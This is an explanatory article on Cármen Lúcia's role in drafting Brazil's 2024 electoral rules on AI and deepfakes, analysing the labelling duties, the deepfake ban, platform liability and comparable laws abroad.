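# Cármen Lúcia and Brazil's 2024 election rules on AI and deepfakes

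## Cármen Lúcia, the electoral court and the making of the 2024 rules

Cármen Lúcia Antunes Rocha (born 19 April 1954 in Montes Claros, Minas Gerais) is a Brazilian constitutional lawyer and a justice of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's constitutional court. In early 2024 she drafted Brazil's rules on artificial intelligence in election campaigns. They require campaigns to label AI-generated material and forbid deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice. A candidate who breaks the ban can be disqualified or, if elected, removed from office. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections, adopted the rules on 27 February as Resolution 23.732, before that October's elections for mayor and city councillor.

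Judges wrote Brazil's rules because judges have run the country's elections since the 1930s. In many countries, a legislature or an election commission would write such rules.

### A court that runs elections

The Electoral Code of 1932 transferred control of elections from legislators to a specialised branch of the judiciary, which the TSE heads. Each of the 26 states and the Federal District has a regional electoral court (TRE), whose decisions can be appealed to the TSE. The TSE judges disputes, organises the voting and issues the detailed rules that candidates must follow. Its rulings are final, except that the STF can review those that conflict with the Constitution or that deny habeas corpus or a writ of mandamus.

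Three of the TSE's seven members are sitting STF justices, and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, the top court for federal law outside constitutional questions. The President of the Republic appoints the other two from a list of six lawyers drawn up by the STF. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. The TSE's presidency rotates among the STF justices, and the internal election is a formality, as Itabira Online (2024) noted when the TSE chose Cármen Lúcia on 7 May 2024.

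Cármen Lúcia was a professor of constitutional law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva nominated her to the STF, which she joined in June 2006. In 2012 she became the first woman to lead the TSE, according to Congresso em Foco's *Cármen Lúcia assume presidência do TSE no lugar de Alexandre de Moraes*, and she held the post until 2013. She presided over the STF from September 2016 to September 2018 and began her second TSE presidency on 3 June 2024.

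Alexandre de Moraes was still president of the court when the AI rules passed. Cármen Lúcia was vice-president and rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text and proposes a decision for colleagues to vote on. Moraes had made her rapporteur in 2023 for all the rules on the municipal elections. As president, she likewise appointed her own vice-president, Kassio Nunes Marques, in December 2025 to prepare the drafts for the 2026 general election, according to the TSE (2026). In both cycles, the judge who drafted the rules was president of the court by the time campaigning started.

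Nunes Marques succeeded Cármen Lúcia as president of the electoral court on 12 May 2026, though some reference pages still list her in the post. Her term ran to 3 June, but she brought the handover forward to give the new leadership time to pick its staff (Mac Cord and Grecchi, 2026). She argued that a June handover would have left little more than 100 days before the vote, a reason also given in *Nunes Marques no comando das eleições* (Mac Cord, 2026).

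### Where the rule-making power comes from

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) cites three provisions as its legal basis, including Article 23, IX of the Electoral Code, which lets the TSE issue the instructions it thinks suitable for carrying out the Code. Another, Article 57-J of Law 9.504 of 1997, the general elections statute, more specifically requires the TSE to regulate internet campaigning according to the technological tools that exist at each election. That requirement seems broad enough to cover a rule about generated video.

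Article 105 of the same law limits the TSE's power to make rules. The court must hear the parties' representatives at a public hearing before it issues them, and only resolutions published by 5 March of an election year apply to that year's vote. The rules must also be regulatory, which means they may fill in the statute but may not restrict rights or set penalties different from those in the law. Most of the argument about the court's power concerns that last limit.

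The TSE has also restricted itself through an internal resolution, which makes its election rules permanent and allows it to amend them only on six listed grounds. These include a new statute, a change in case law, and technological development in the equipment and services used in elections. Resolution 23.732 therefore takes the form of amendments to Resolution 23.610 of 2019, the standing rules on election advertising. In her written vote, Cármen Lúcia quoted all six grounds but did not say which of them covered AI.

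### The 2022 measures and the Supreme Court's ruling

On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the TSE had already adopted *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022), with Moraes as rapporteur. It banned spreading claims that were knowingly false or seriously out of context and that affected the integrity of the electoral process. It raised fines and let the court suspend accounts that habitually spread such claims and restrict whole platforms that kept disobeying its orders. It also let the TSE's president extend a removal order to identical copies without a new decision by the full court.

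The next day, the Prosecutor-General asked the STF to strike down most of the resolution's operative articles (Procuradoria-Geral da República, *Petição Inicial AJCONST/PGR Nº 743894/2022*, 2022). The case, ADI 7261, was a type of suit that challenges a rule without needing a concrete dispute. The Prosecutor-General argued mainly that the TSE had invented prohibitions, penalties and investigative procedures that only a law passed by Congress could create, and also objected that the power over identical copies gave one judge too much authority.

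In a provisional vote on 25 October 2022, Justice Edson Fachin, the rapporteur, made a preliminary finding that the TSE had stayed within its powers (STF, 2022). With the run-off days away, he wrote, the STF should defer to the electoral authority and even allow it some regulatory experimentation against disinformation. The final ruling, on 19 December 2023, upheld the entire resolution, according to *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), a case summary by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression.

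Fachin responded to the argument about Congress that the pending bills on fake news were not law because Congress had not voted on them. He argued that an electoral court facing an election already under way had to work with the rules in force, including its own. He also rejected the charge of censorship, arguing that the court acted only after publication and only during the election period.

Justice André Mendonça agreed with much of this but dissented on two articles, on suspending accounts and restricting platforms. He objected that suspending an account blocks lawful posts as well as unlawful ones, so "the possibility of any expression is cut off". He also thought that such broad rules were primarily a matter for Congress. He argued that the TSE's discretion to define fake news, read to its full extent, would leave little need for Bill 2630 of 2020, the main proposal on platform regulation.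 Mendonça has been the TSE's vice-president since May 2026, which gives his reservations more weight than a lone partial dissent normally carries.

Moraes, who had been rapporteur of the resolution at the TSE, voted at the STF to uphold it and described it as a tool of democratic self-defence. His role in both courts makes the STF a less independent check on the electoral court than it formally appears. Academics continued to dispute the measures after the ruling. In *Direct Action of Unconstitutionality (ADI) No. 7261*, Zimpel and Marques re-examined the decision and asked whether the measures amounted to prior restraint.

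### From the January draft to the February vote

Cármen Lúcia worked with a group of staff from her office, the TSE presidency and the court's technical departments. Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns, which a commentary in Correio Braziliense (2024) gave as a reason why the TSE had taken the lead. The court put its drafts online in January 2024, and any person or company could respond through a web form until 19 January (O Jacaré, *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje*, 2024). She then led three days of hearings, with election advertising scheduled for the last day, 25 January (TSE, *Audiência Pública*).

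The draft relied mainly on disclosure. It let campaigns use manipulated material if they disclosed the manipulation, and banned outright only fabricated content that spread false or badly distorted facts. The final text went much further.

| Subject | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Required for content made or altered with digital technology, including AI | Required for multimedia content generated with AI |
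| Fabricated content that spreads falsehoods | Banned | Banned |
| Deepfakes | No separate rule | Banned, even with the person's consent |
| Chatbots and avatars | No rule | Allowed with a label, but they may not pose as the candidate or another real person |
| Fine for online disinformation | No rule | An existing fine in the elections statute applies |

All three new rules came out of the consultation. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) prints the draft, the suggestions and the rapporteur's decisions side by side. Cármen Lúcia accepted a suggestion to prohibit synthesised human images and voices in audio and video advertising. She accepted in part another suggestion, which would have barred the use of anyone's likeness, living or dead, without express permission. The final rule covers living, dead and fictitious people, and it applies even when permission has been given.

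She rejected two milder proposals. One would have allowed deepfakes in advertising if a prominent warning came at the start, and the other would have permitted AI for positive or informative content. She also rejected proposals stricter than her own text, including a ban on nearly all digital manipulation beyond improvements to picture and sound quality, and a requirement that campaigns file an "algorithmic impact assessment" at least 90 days before the election period. She partly accepted a proposal to limit chatbots to pre-programmed questions and answers and to forbid language models from speaking as the candidate. The final rule drops the first restriction and keeps a version of the second.

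It is unclear who proposed the deepfake ban. The table does not list names or the rapporteur's reasons. According to her written vote, she used 58 suggestions for the advertising rules, accepted 96 in part and refused 243. Those accepted in part included proposals from the TSE's own justices, specialists in digital technology and the public, so any of them may have influenced the wording. She explained the refusals only in general terms, saying that some proposals conflicted with the Constitution, statute or case law, some added nothing technically or did not suit the rules' purpose, and some repeated the draft.

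Cármen Lúcia also did not use the vote to argue for the ban. Her slides, published as the TSE's *Principais pontos das resoluções das Eleições 2024* (2024), open with an electoral calendar of 299 events across 5,569 municipalities. They list eleven main changes, starting with protection for artists and influencers who voice political opinions of their own accord. AI comes tenth, where she describes the deepfake rule as an "absolute prohibition" and moves on. Justices were less reserved about the AI rules. According to the Correio Braziliense commentary, they praised them as among the most modern in the world and as a guarantee of the voter's freedom to choose.

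The TSE approved the text by majority on 27 February. The one partial dissenter, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, objected to a clause that stops campaigns from buying search results keyed to an opponent's name, so all seven judges, including Nunes Marques, agreed on the AI rules. Congresso em Foco reported that the resolution was one of twelve that the court passed for the municipal elections with Cármen Lúcia as rapporteur. It appeared in the court's official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024), on 4 March, one day before the statutory deadline.

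### Does the 2023 ruling cover the AI rules?

The STF's ruling in ADI 7261 supports the 2024 resolution only in part, because the court decided it ten weeks before the TSE's vote, on a different text written in different circumstances. The 2024 resolution is easier to defend on procedure than its predecessor. The TSE held the hearing that Article 105 requires, met the March deadline and gave campaigns seven months' notice, whereas in 2022 it changed the rules between the two rounds of an election. But because the TSE acted so far ahead of the 2024 election, Fachin's argument from urgency does not apply to the new resolution.

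The substance is harder to defend. The 2022 resolution dealt with falsehoods about the electoral process, but the deepfake ban also covers a truthful, clearly labelled video that a candidate makes with a synthetic version of his or her own voice. Under Article 105, TSE rules may not restrict rights. The court can point to Article 242 of the Electoral Code, which has long forbidden advertising designed to create artificial emotional states in the public. The 2024 resolution expressly extends that prohibition to fabricated audio and video, but only where the material spreads false or gravely distorted facts. To ban truthful deepfakes, the TSE can rely only on its general powers and on Article 57-J's instruction to keep up with technology. I think that is a weak basis for an absolute ban, though a reasonable one for a labelling rule.

 

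The resolution is drafted more carefully on penalties and creates none of its own. It classes a breach as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which the law already punishes with loss of registration or mandate, and it refers to an existing offence in the Electoral Code. The fine comes from Article 57-D of the elections statute, which was written to address anonymous posting. The TSE can therefore say that it respected Article 105. But under the statute on abuse of power, judges must weigh the gravity of the circumstances in each case, while under the resolution any deepfake used to help or harm a candidacy automatically counts as abuse.

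## What the February 2024 rules ban and what they require to be labelled

Campaigns in Brazil may publish most AI-generated material if they disclose it, but they may not publish deepfakes at all. In the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), Article 9-B sets out the labelling duty, Article 9-C contains the bans and Article 9-H deals with the fine. Article 3-C extends the labelling duty and the bans to political and electoral content published outside the campaign period.

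### Labels, exemptions and chatbots

Article 9-B applies when a campaign uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The person responsible for the advertising must disclose the fabrication or manipulation and name the technology used. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible. Audio clips must begin with the notice. Still images need a label or watermark, as well as a notice in the audio description for blind voters. Video needs both the opening notice and the label, and printed material needs a notice on every page or side that uses the AI content. The resolution's definition of synthetic content includes text, but Article 9-B covers only images and sounds, so chatbot-written text in a leaflet appears to need no notice.

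Campaigns do not need to include the notice when they improve the quality of a picture or recording, produce logos and other elements of visual identity, or use customary campaign marketing techniques. The resolution's example of a customary technique is a montage in which candidates and supporters seem to pose for a single photograph, a familiar feature of campaign leaflets. A council candidate can therefore appear, without a notice, beside a governor who supports her but whom she has never met.

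The resolution is less clear about where retouching ends and fabrication begins. It defines synthetic content as material that digital technology has generated or "significantly modified". Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, criticise the TSE for leaving "significantly" undefined. They expect disputes over what needs a label and think campaigns could exploit the gap.

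Chatbots and avatars that talk to voters on a campaign's behalf need the same notice, and they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A party's WhatsApp assistant can explain the candidate's health policy, for example, but it cannot pose as the candidate. If a campaign breaks the labelling or chatbot rules, the content must come down or the service must stop immediately, on the platform's initiative or a judge's order. The resolution also allows an investigation under Article 9-C, which carries heavier penalties.

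### The two bans in Article 9-C

The opening clause of Article 9-C covers fabricated or manipulated content in any form, from a doctored photo to a forged document. To find a breach, a judge must conclude that the content spreads notoriously untrue or out-of-context facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election.

Paragraph 1, the deepfake ban, has neither condition. It applies to any deepfake in audio, video or both that serves to harm or favour a candidacy, but not to still images. A judge does not have to consider whether the message is false, whether the person agreed or whether any voter would think the clip was real. The paragraph does not mention AI, so it also covers deepfakes made with conventional editing software.

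In ordinary usage, a deepfake is a convincing imitation. Magro and Andrade, quoted by Leite and Azeredo, describe it as realistic enough that an unwary observer would not notice the trick. Paragraph 1 does not say that the imitation must be convincing, so lawyers have read it in two ways, as *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) explains. On a literal reading, any synthetic image or voice in a campaign video is illegal, even if nobody meant to mislead voters. On a narrower reading, a clip is illegal only if it is hyper-realistic and also looks authentic. The TSE did not change the wording when it revised the rules in March 2026, so the courts had to choose between the two readings.

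The same revision added a rule that from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Boselli and colleagues presume the TSE was thinking of the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires. Hours before voting began there, an AI-generated video showed Mauricio Macri, the former president, announcing that his party colleague Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn and asking people to vote for her opponent.

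On the literal reading, as they point out, the blackout seems to forbid what paragraph 1 already forbids year-round. The blackout makes more sense if some labelled AI videos of politicians are otherwise lawful, which gives the narrower reading some support. This support isn't conclusive, because the blackout also covers still images, which paragraph 1 leaves out.

### Penalties and proof

Under Article 9-H, a judge who orders a deepfake or a damaging fabrication removed from the internet can also impose the fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 in Article 57-D of the elections statute. Article 9-H does not mention the labelling rule in Article 9-B, so a missing label alone does not lead to this fine. A campaign that publishes a deepfake under its own name can argue that the fine was meant for anonymous posting and should not apply to it.

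Article 9-C punishes violations of both bans with loss of registration or mandate, the penalty campaigns have most reason to fear. It also calls for an investigation under Article 323 of the Electoral Code, where the relevant offence concerns video with untrue content about parties or candidates. A mayor could therefore lose office over a deepfake whose content is true, even if it isn't a crime under Article 323.

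Since March 2026, judges have also been able to shift the burden of proof to an accused campaign, giving reasons, if showing digital manipulation would be too burdensome for the complainant. The accused must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. Boselli and colleagues accept the rule's purpose but warn that campaigns could use it against genuine footage. Someone who filmed a real speech on a phone may have no record proving that AI wasn't used, and someone who reposted the clip will know even less about how it was made.

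### Five invented cases

Under the February 2024 rules, a candidate for mayor who loses her voice in the last month of the campaign cannot legally have software read her manifesto in a clone of it. The clip is synthetic audio that favours a candidacy, so it is illegal even with her permission and a notice at the start. It would probably still be illegal if the ban covered only realistic content, since a good clone sounds authentic.

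Suppose a party, with the family's blessing, generates a video of its late founder endorsing his grandson. Paragraph 1 expressly covers the dead, so the video is illegal. If the founder never endorsed the grandson, the opening clause may also apply, because the video spreads a falsehood. The party could still use genuine archive footage.

The hardest case is an obvious cartoon parody, such as a video that shows a rival as a squeaky-voiced pirate burying the city budget on a beach. No voter would mistake it for a recording, yet it digitally creates the image and voice of a living person in order to harm a candidacy. Read literally, paragraph 1 bans the video, even if an animator drew every frame on a computer without AI. If the ban covers only realistic content, the parody is lawful, but it needs a label if AI produced it. A regional court was similarly tolerant in 2024, when it allowed a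 joke newscast that used a well-known presenter's image.

An AI still image of the same rival is treated differently. If it shows him taking a bribe he never took, the opening clause of Article 9-C probably applies. If it shows him asleep at his desk under a clear AI label, and voters would take it as a comment on how hard he works, the campaign has a good argument that it is legal. If the campaign animates the picture for even three seconds, it falls under the deepfake ban. The resolution doesn't explain this difference, though a still image can spread as widely as a short clip.

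The colour-corrected photo needs no label. Article 9-B exempts quality adjustments, and a change of tone is hardly a "significant" modification, so the photo does not count as synthetic content anyway. For video, the definition matters more than the exemption, because the exemptions in Article 9-B lift only the duty to label, and Article 9-C, which bans deepfakes, has no exemptions. A campaign that brightens a video therefore has to rely on the word "significantly" in the definition to avoid the ban.

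### Why consent makes no difference

Cármen Lúcia published no reason for refusing an exception for consent, but her choice is defensible. The rule is mainly meant to protect voters, and a synthetic endorsement can mislead them even if the endorser consented to it. An exception would also require judges to check authorisations in the middle of a campaign, when a forged or backdated one could keep a clip online until after the vote. Relatives would have to decide for the dead, and nobody could consent for a fictitious person.

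This case holds only if labels don't prevent deception, because otherwise a clear notice would stop the candidate with the cloned voice from misleading anyone. Leite and Azeredo doubt that notices are enough, and expect many voters to ignore them as they ignore terms of use and cookie banners. The analogy is plausible, but they don't measure what voters do. Their doubt also undermines Article 9-B, in which the TSE relies on labels for still images and chatbots. They are no more confident about prohibition, because they think even a severe penalty cannot undo the effect of a clip that has already spread. On that view, fast court action matters more than a broad ban.

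The TSE could have made a narrow, workable exception by letting candidates use labelled AI-generated versions of their own voices to deliver their own words, while keeping the ban for everyone else. Judges would then have had to verify only the candidate's permission, and the candidate would already have been before the court.

### The objection from satire

Neither Article 9-B nor Article 9-C has an exception for humour. In South Korea, the digital rights group Open Net filed a constitutional complaint against a similar ban on 1 October 2025. In *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), the group objects that the law treats a technology as harmful whatever people say with it. Its examples include satire of a candidate's misconduct, reconstructions of proven events for which no footage survives, and virtual personas that let people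 who fear retaliation campaign anonymously. It adds that an existing offence already allowed South Korea to punish deepfakes that present false facts.

The opening clause of Article 9-C already bans damaging falsehoods, so paragraph 1 mostly adds a ban on content that is true, harmless or a matter of opinion. The best practical defence of paragraph 1 is that a judge can establish that a video is synthetic faster than that its message is false, and a few days matter during an election. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, likewise argued that a general law on falsehoods was not enough and that the government needed a specific tool against deepfakes of candidates. But the need for speed does not justify banning obvious jokes such as the pirate cartoon.

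Brazil's case law makes the omission harder to defend. In June 2018, while Cármen Lúcia presided over the STF, the court unanimously struck down provisions of the elections statute that stopped broadcasters from using montage and similar effects to ridicule candidates (ADI 4451). A court could hold campaigns to a stricter standard than broadcasters, but paragraph 1, read literally, would forbid a party's online video from using much the same mockery that the STF had protected on television.

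### How other jurisdictions draw the line

South Korea and Singapore have the laws closest to Brazil's, and Verfassungsblog (2024) described both as blanket deepfake bans. The EU relies on disclosure. California tried a ban that exempted labelled satire, but lost in court.

| Jurisdiction | Ban or label | Does consent matter? | Who must comply | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ban on audio and video deepfakes; label for other AI images and sounds | No | Anyone responsible for election advertising | All year | Removal, fine, loss of registration or mandate |
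| South Korea | Ban near elections; label at other times | No | Anyone | Ban in the 90 days before the vote | Up to 7 years in prison or a fine of 10–50 million won |
| Singapore | Ban | No exception for favourable content | Anyone who publishes or reposts | From the election writ to the close of polls | Criminal prosecution |
| EU | Label | No | AI providers and professional users | All year | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
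| California, AB 2839 (no longer enforceable) | Ban, except for labelled satire | The test was malice | Anyone who distributed the content | 120 days before the vote, sometimes 60 days after | Damages |

South Korea's ban, in force since January 2024, covers still images but applies only to material that is "difficult to distinguish from reality". Open Net called the ban unprecedented in the world, but Brazil's paragraph 1 goes further in one respect because it has no such requirement. South Korea's election commission did not file its first criminal complaint until May 2025, against three people over fake images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. That December it reported fines of 5 million won each for two people, half the statutory minimum for a criminal conviction.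 MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) treats these fines as the first enforcement. The ban still applied before the local elections of June 2026, when officials said that closed online groups were exposing the limits of enforcement, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*.

Singapore's law is narrower. It covers online election advertising in which a candidate realistically appears to say or do something they did not, and it excludes people who are not standing, as Mothership (2024) reported when the bill reached parliament. It would therefore not cover the dead founder's endorsement. It would probably cover the candidate's cloned voice, since the minister responsible told parliament that favourable content counts too, according to The Edge Singapore. As in Brazil, editing without AI can break the law. The ban first applied for less than three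 weeks, from 15 April 2025 until polls closed on 3 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025).

The EU's transparency rules would ban none of the five invented cases. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks to their output, and professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes. Legislators delayed only the marking duty until 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market. That deadline has now passed. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the new duties on the day they took effect.

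In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) asks whether content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it. A generated video of a politician giving a speech meets that test, while colour correction and an AI cartoon of a historical scene generally do not. The duty to disclose a deepfake applies even if the person shown gave permission. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, which the executive would presumably have approved. The duty is lighter when satire is evident, so a comedian may disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. Brazil could adopt that provision and still ban realistic clips.

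The same objections succeeded in a federal court in California, where political speech has much stronger protection. Assembly Bill 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 17 September 2024, prohibited the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive" election content and allowed claims for damages, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Judge John Mendez suspended the law two weeks later and struck it down on 29 August 2025. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that he objected to the compulsory label as well as the ban, because the label forced satirists to speak. By that standard, both Article 9-B and Article 9-C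 could be struck down.

Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields them from liability for users' posts. The Washington Times (2025) covered both decisions. The AB 2655 case had reached the regional federal appeals court by March 2026, according to Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026). A separate California law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements was still in force when *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported the first injunction.

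All four of these jurisdictions, including California in its struck-down law, limit their deepfake rules to material that looks real or could deceive, but Brazil's ban as worded has no such limit.

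## Platform duties and her case for regulating online lies, 2024–2026

Deepfakes that break the ban are usually hosted on services the campaign doesn't control, so Resolution 23.732 also imposes duties on platforms. One of those duties conflicted with a federal statute when the TSE adopted it. The STF removed most of the conflict in June 2025, with Cármen Lúcia in the majority. A year later, she defended restrictions on online lies as protecting the freedom to vote.

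### What Articles 9-D and 9-E demand

Article 9-D of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's resolution covers every platform that carries political or electoral content. Platforms must adopt and publicise measures against notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised claims that could affect the integrity of the electoral process. These measures include suitable terms of use, complaint channels and better recommendation systems. In election years, platforms must also assess how their services affect the integrity of the election, including the risk of political violence against women.

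Platforms may not sell promotion for such falsehoods, including paid priority in search results. When a platform detects such a falsehood or a user reports one, the platform must immediately stop promoting it, cut off its advertising income and block access to it, then investigate the accounts involved. An electoral court can order the platform to promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach as the original paid promotion. Under paragraph 4, these obligations arise from a "duty of care" and do not depend on notice from a judge.

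Article 9-D has no penalty of its own. Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if during the election period they fail to remove content and accounts immediately in five cases:

- anti-democratic acts that match listed crimes in the Penal Code;
- notorious falsehoods that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting;
- grave and immediate threats of violence against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff, or against court buildings;
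- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideology;
- digitally fabricated or manipulated content, including AI material, without the labels that the resolution requires.

The last case fits badly with the rest of the resolution because it depends on labelling. A platform risks liability for a harmless AI landscape in a campaign video if the notice is missing. But a labelled deepfake of a candidate, which Article 9-C forbids, is not on the list unless it also falls into another category. The first case seems to cite the wrong article of the Penal Code. It cites Article 296, on forged official seals, while the STF's later list of the same crimes cites Article 286, on incitement.

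Article 9-E also does not specify when the duty to act "immediately" begins. If it begins at publication, a platform would have to screen everything its users post. Article 9-D suggests a more workable reading, in which the duty begins when the platform detects the content or receives a complaint.

### The conflict with Article 19

Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made platforms liable for users' posts only if they ignored a specific court order. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, describe it as a shield with two existing exceptions, one of them for intimate images published without consent. Cortez and Pilati (2026), in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, explain that Congress created this protection to stop platforms from deleting lawful posts for fear of having to pay damages.

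The TSE could reconcile Article 9-D with that law by arguing that a duty to run complaint channels or assess risks is separate from liability for a user's post. Article 9-E is harder to reconcile because it imposes civil liability without a court order, and a resolution ranks below a statute. The elections statute adds to the difficulty, because its Article 57-B requires a specific court order before a platform becomes liable for paid political content.

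In April 2024 Google announced that it would stop accepting political advertising in Brazil from May, citing the new election rules. Article 27-A requires any platform that sells political promotion to keep a searchable, real-time archive showing each advertisement's content, cost, payer and target audience. The definition of political content covers parties, officeholders, bills and the exercise of political rights, regardless of how the platform classifies the advertisement. Companies already selling promotion had 60 days to comply.

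The archive is sensible because it lets journalists and rival campaigns see who is paying to reach whom. But the definition was so broad that selling any political advertising became costly, and campaigns could no longer buy it on Google's search engine or YouTube.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

Article 19 reached the STF through two disputes unrelated to elections. In Theme 987, Facebook had left up a fake profile used to insult people, despite a complaint from the woman whose name was on it. In Theme 533, Google's former social network Orkut had refused to delete a community that called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable".

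On 26 June 2025 the STF held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court's summary of the case, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, names the dissenters as André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques, who wanted to keep the court-order rule in every case. Fachin is now president of the STF, and Nunes Marques and Mendonça are president and vice-president of the TSE, so the dissenters lead the two courts that will apply the ruling.

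The majority replaced one rule with several. According to Coutinho (2026), in *No STF, Toffoli aponta ajustes em decisão sobre Marco Civil da Internet*, civil society groups, companies and platforms then filed nine motions for clarification. The STF answered them on 17 June 2026. TRF6, a federal appeals court, printed the revised text in its bulletin, *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026).

| Content or service | When a platform is liable under the 2025 ruling | What changed in June 2026 |
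|---|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general; fake accounts | When it fails to remove them after a notice, without a court order | Liability is joint, but for crimes and unlawful acts a platform can escape it by showing reasonable doubt after careful review |
| Attacks on a person's honour | Only after it disobeys a court order | The rule covers civil wrongs as well as crimes |
| Paid promotion and artificial distribution networks | Presumed without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time | The presumption is now expressly one of fault, which the platform can rebut |
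| Listed grave crimes, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy | When it fails systemically to prevent or remove them; isolated posts follow the notice rule | Platforms get 60 days to comply, and a court can provisionally block a removal |
| Email, closed meetings and private messages | Only after it disobeys a court order | Other services that do not influence the flow of content join the list |
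| Elections | Electoral law and TSE rules continue to apply | No change |

Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, reported that the court proclaimed the revised text unanimously and made the decision final immediately. According to Trench Rossi's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026), the amendments left the overall structure intact. But the reasonable-doubt defence is important to platforms because it gives them a legal reason to leave a disputed post online.

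The exception for elections protects Article 9-E from the charge that it contradicts Article 19. It doesn't settle whether the TSE had the power to write Article 9-E, because the STF was not reviewing that resolution. The exception also preserves electoral legislation, including Article 57-B, which requires a court order, while the TSE's resolution requires none. The new liability rules generally apply only from 5 August 2025, too late to remove the conflict for the 2024 municipal elections.

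As a result, platforms face stricter liability for some election material than for content that seems far more dangerous. If a platform overlooks a single video encouraging self-harm, the general rules make it liable only after a notice, unless the failure is systemic. If it overlooks an unlabelled AI video about a candidate during the campaign, Article 9-E requires neither notice nor systemic failure and provides no defence of reasonable doubt. An approaching vote can justify faster action, but it is harder to see why it should justify liability without notice.

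### Her vote

Cármen Lúcia voted on 25 June 2025, after a majority had formed. Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime* counts her vote as one for unconstitutionality. *Fachin na contramão sobre redes* (Patriolino and Marinho, 2025) reports more precisely that she held that courts should keep Article 19 but interpret it in line with the Constitution. Under that interpretation, a court order could still be required in some situations, such as crimes against honour.

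The article's scorecard instead groups her with Dias Toffoli, Luiz Fux and Alexandre de Moraes, as justices who would drop the court-order requirement entirely. It lists Luís Roberto Barroso, Flávio Dino, Cristiano Zanin and Gilmar Mendes as those who would keep it for honour crimes. The description in the article's text is more specific and fits the outcome better, since the justices agreed the final text by consensus and it kept the requirement for honour crimes. TRF6 also does not list her among the dissenters on any of the points that divided the court in June 2026. For example, Mendonça and Nunes Marques opposed joint liability, and Dino opposed the reasonable-doubt defence.

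Cármen Lúcia began by rejecting censorship, which she said was constitutionally, ethically, morally and even spiritually forbidden. But she also rejected a public square of "213 million small sovereign tyrants", roughly one for each Brazilian. She argued that sovereignty belongs to Brazil and its law, so everyone must follow the rules.

Moraes argued that platforms should answer for content they position, promote and earn money from, and pointed out that they police copyright because failing to do so costs them money, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported. Toffoli thought Article 19 could not protect fundamental rights online. Barroso, quoted by Cortez and Pilati, stressed that platforms are no longer neutral intermediaries because their algorithms determine what people see.

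These arguments support the result better than her remark about tyrants. Users were already subject to the law under Article 19, since a victim could sue the author of a post and ask a judge to order its removal. The dispute was over when the platform should also be liable, and the power of its algorithms bears directly on that question. Her remark explains why speech needs legal limits, which few of her colleagues would have denied.

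### Her argument about the freedom to vote

In her inaugural speech as TSE president on 3 June 2024, Cármen Lúcia warned of an "algorithm of hate" and treated lies spread through platforms as an attack on democracy. She explained this view more fully on 9 June 2026 in a remote speech to the Brazilian Internet Congress in Brasília. The STF would begin hearing the motions on Article 19 the next day.

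She described the electoral courts' problem as a "war of the five Vs", according to *Cármen Lúcia alerta que IA e desinformação sufocam a liberdade de escolha* (Mac Cord, 2026): volume, variety, velocity, virality and verisimilitude. Verisimilitude is the ability to imitate images and voices so faithfully that people have little reason to doubt them. She argued that AI can create situations that are plausible but untrue. The combination deprives citizens of the distance they need to think critically, and leaves their freedoms "handcuffed".

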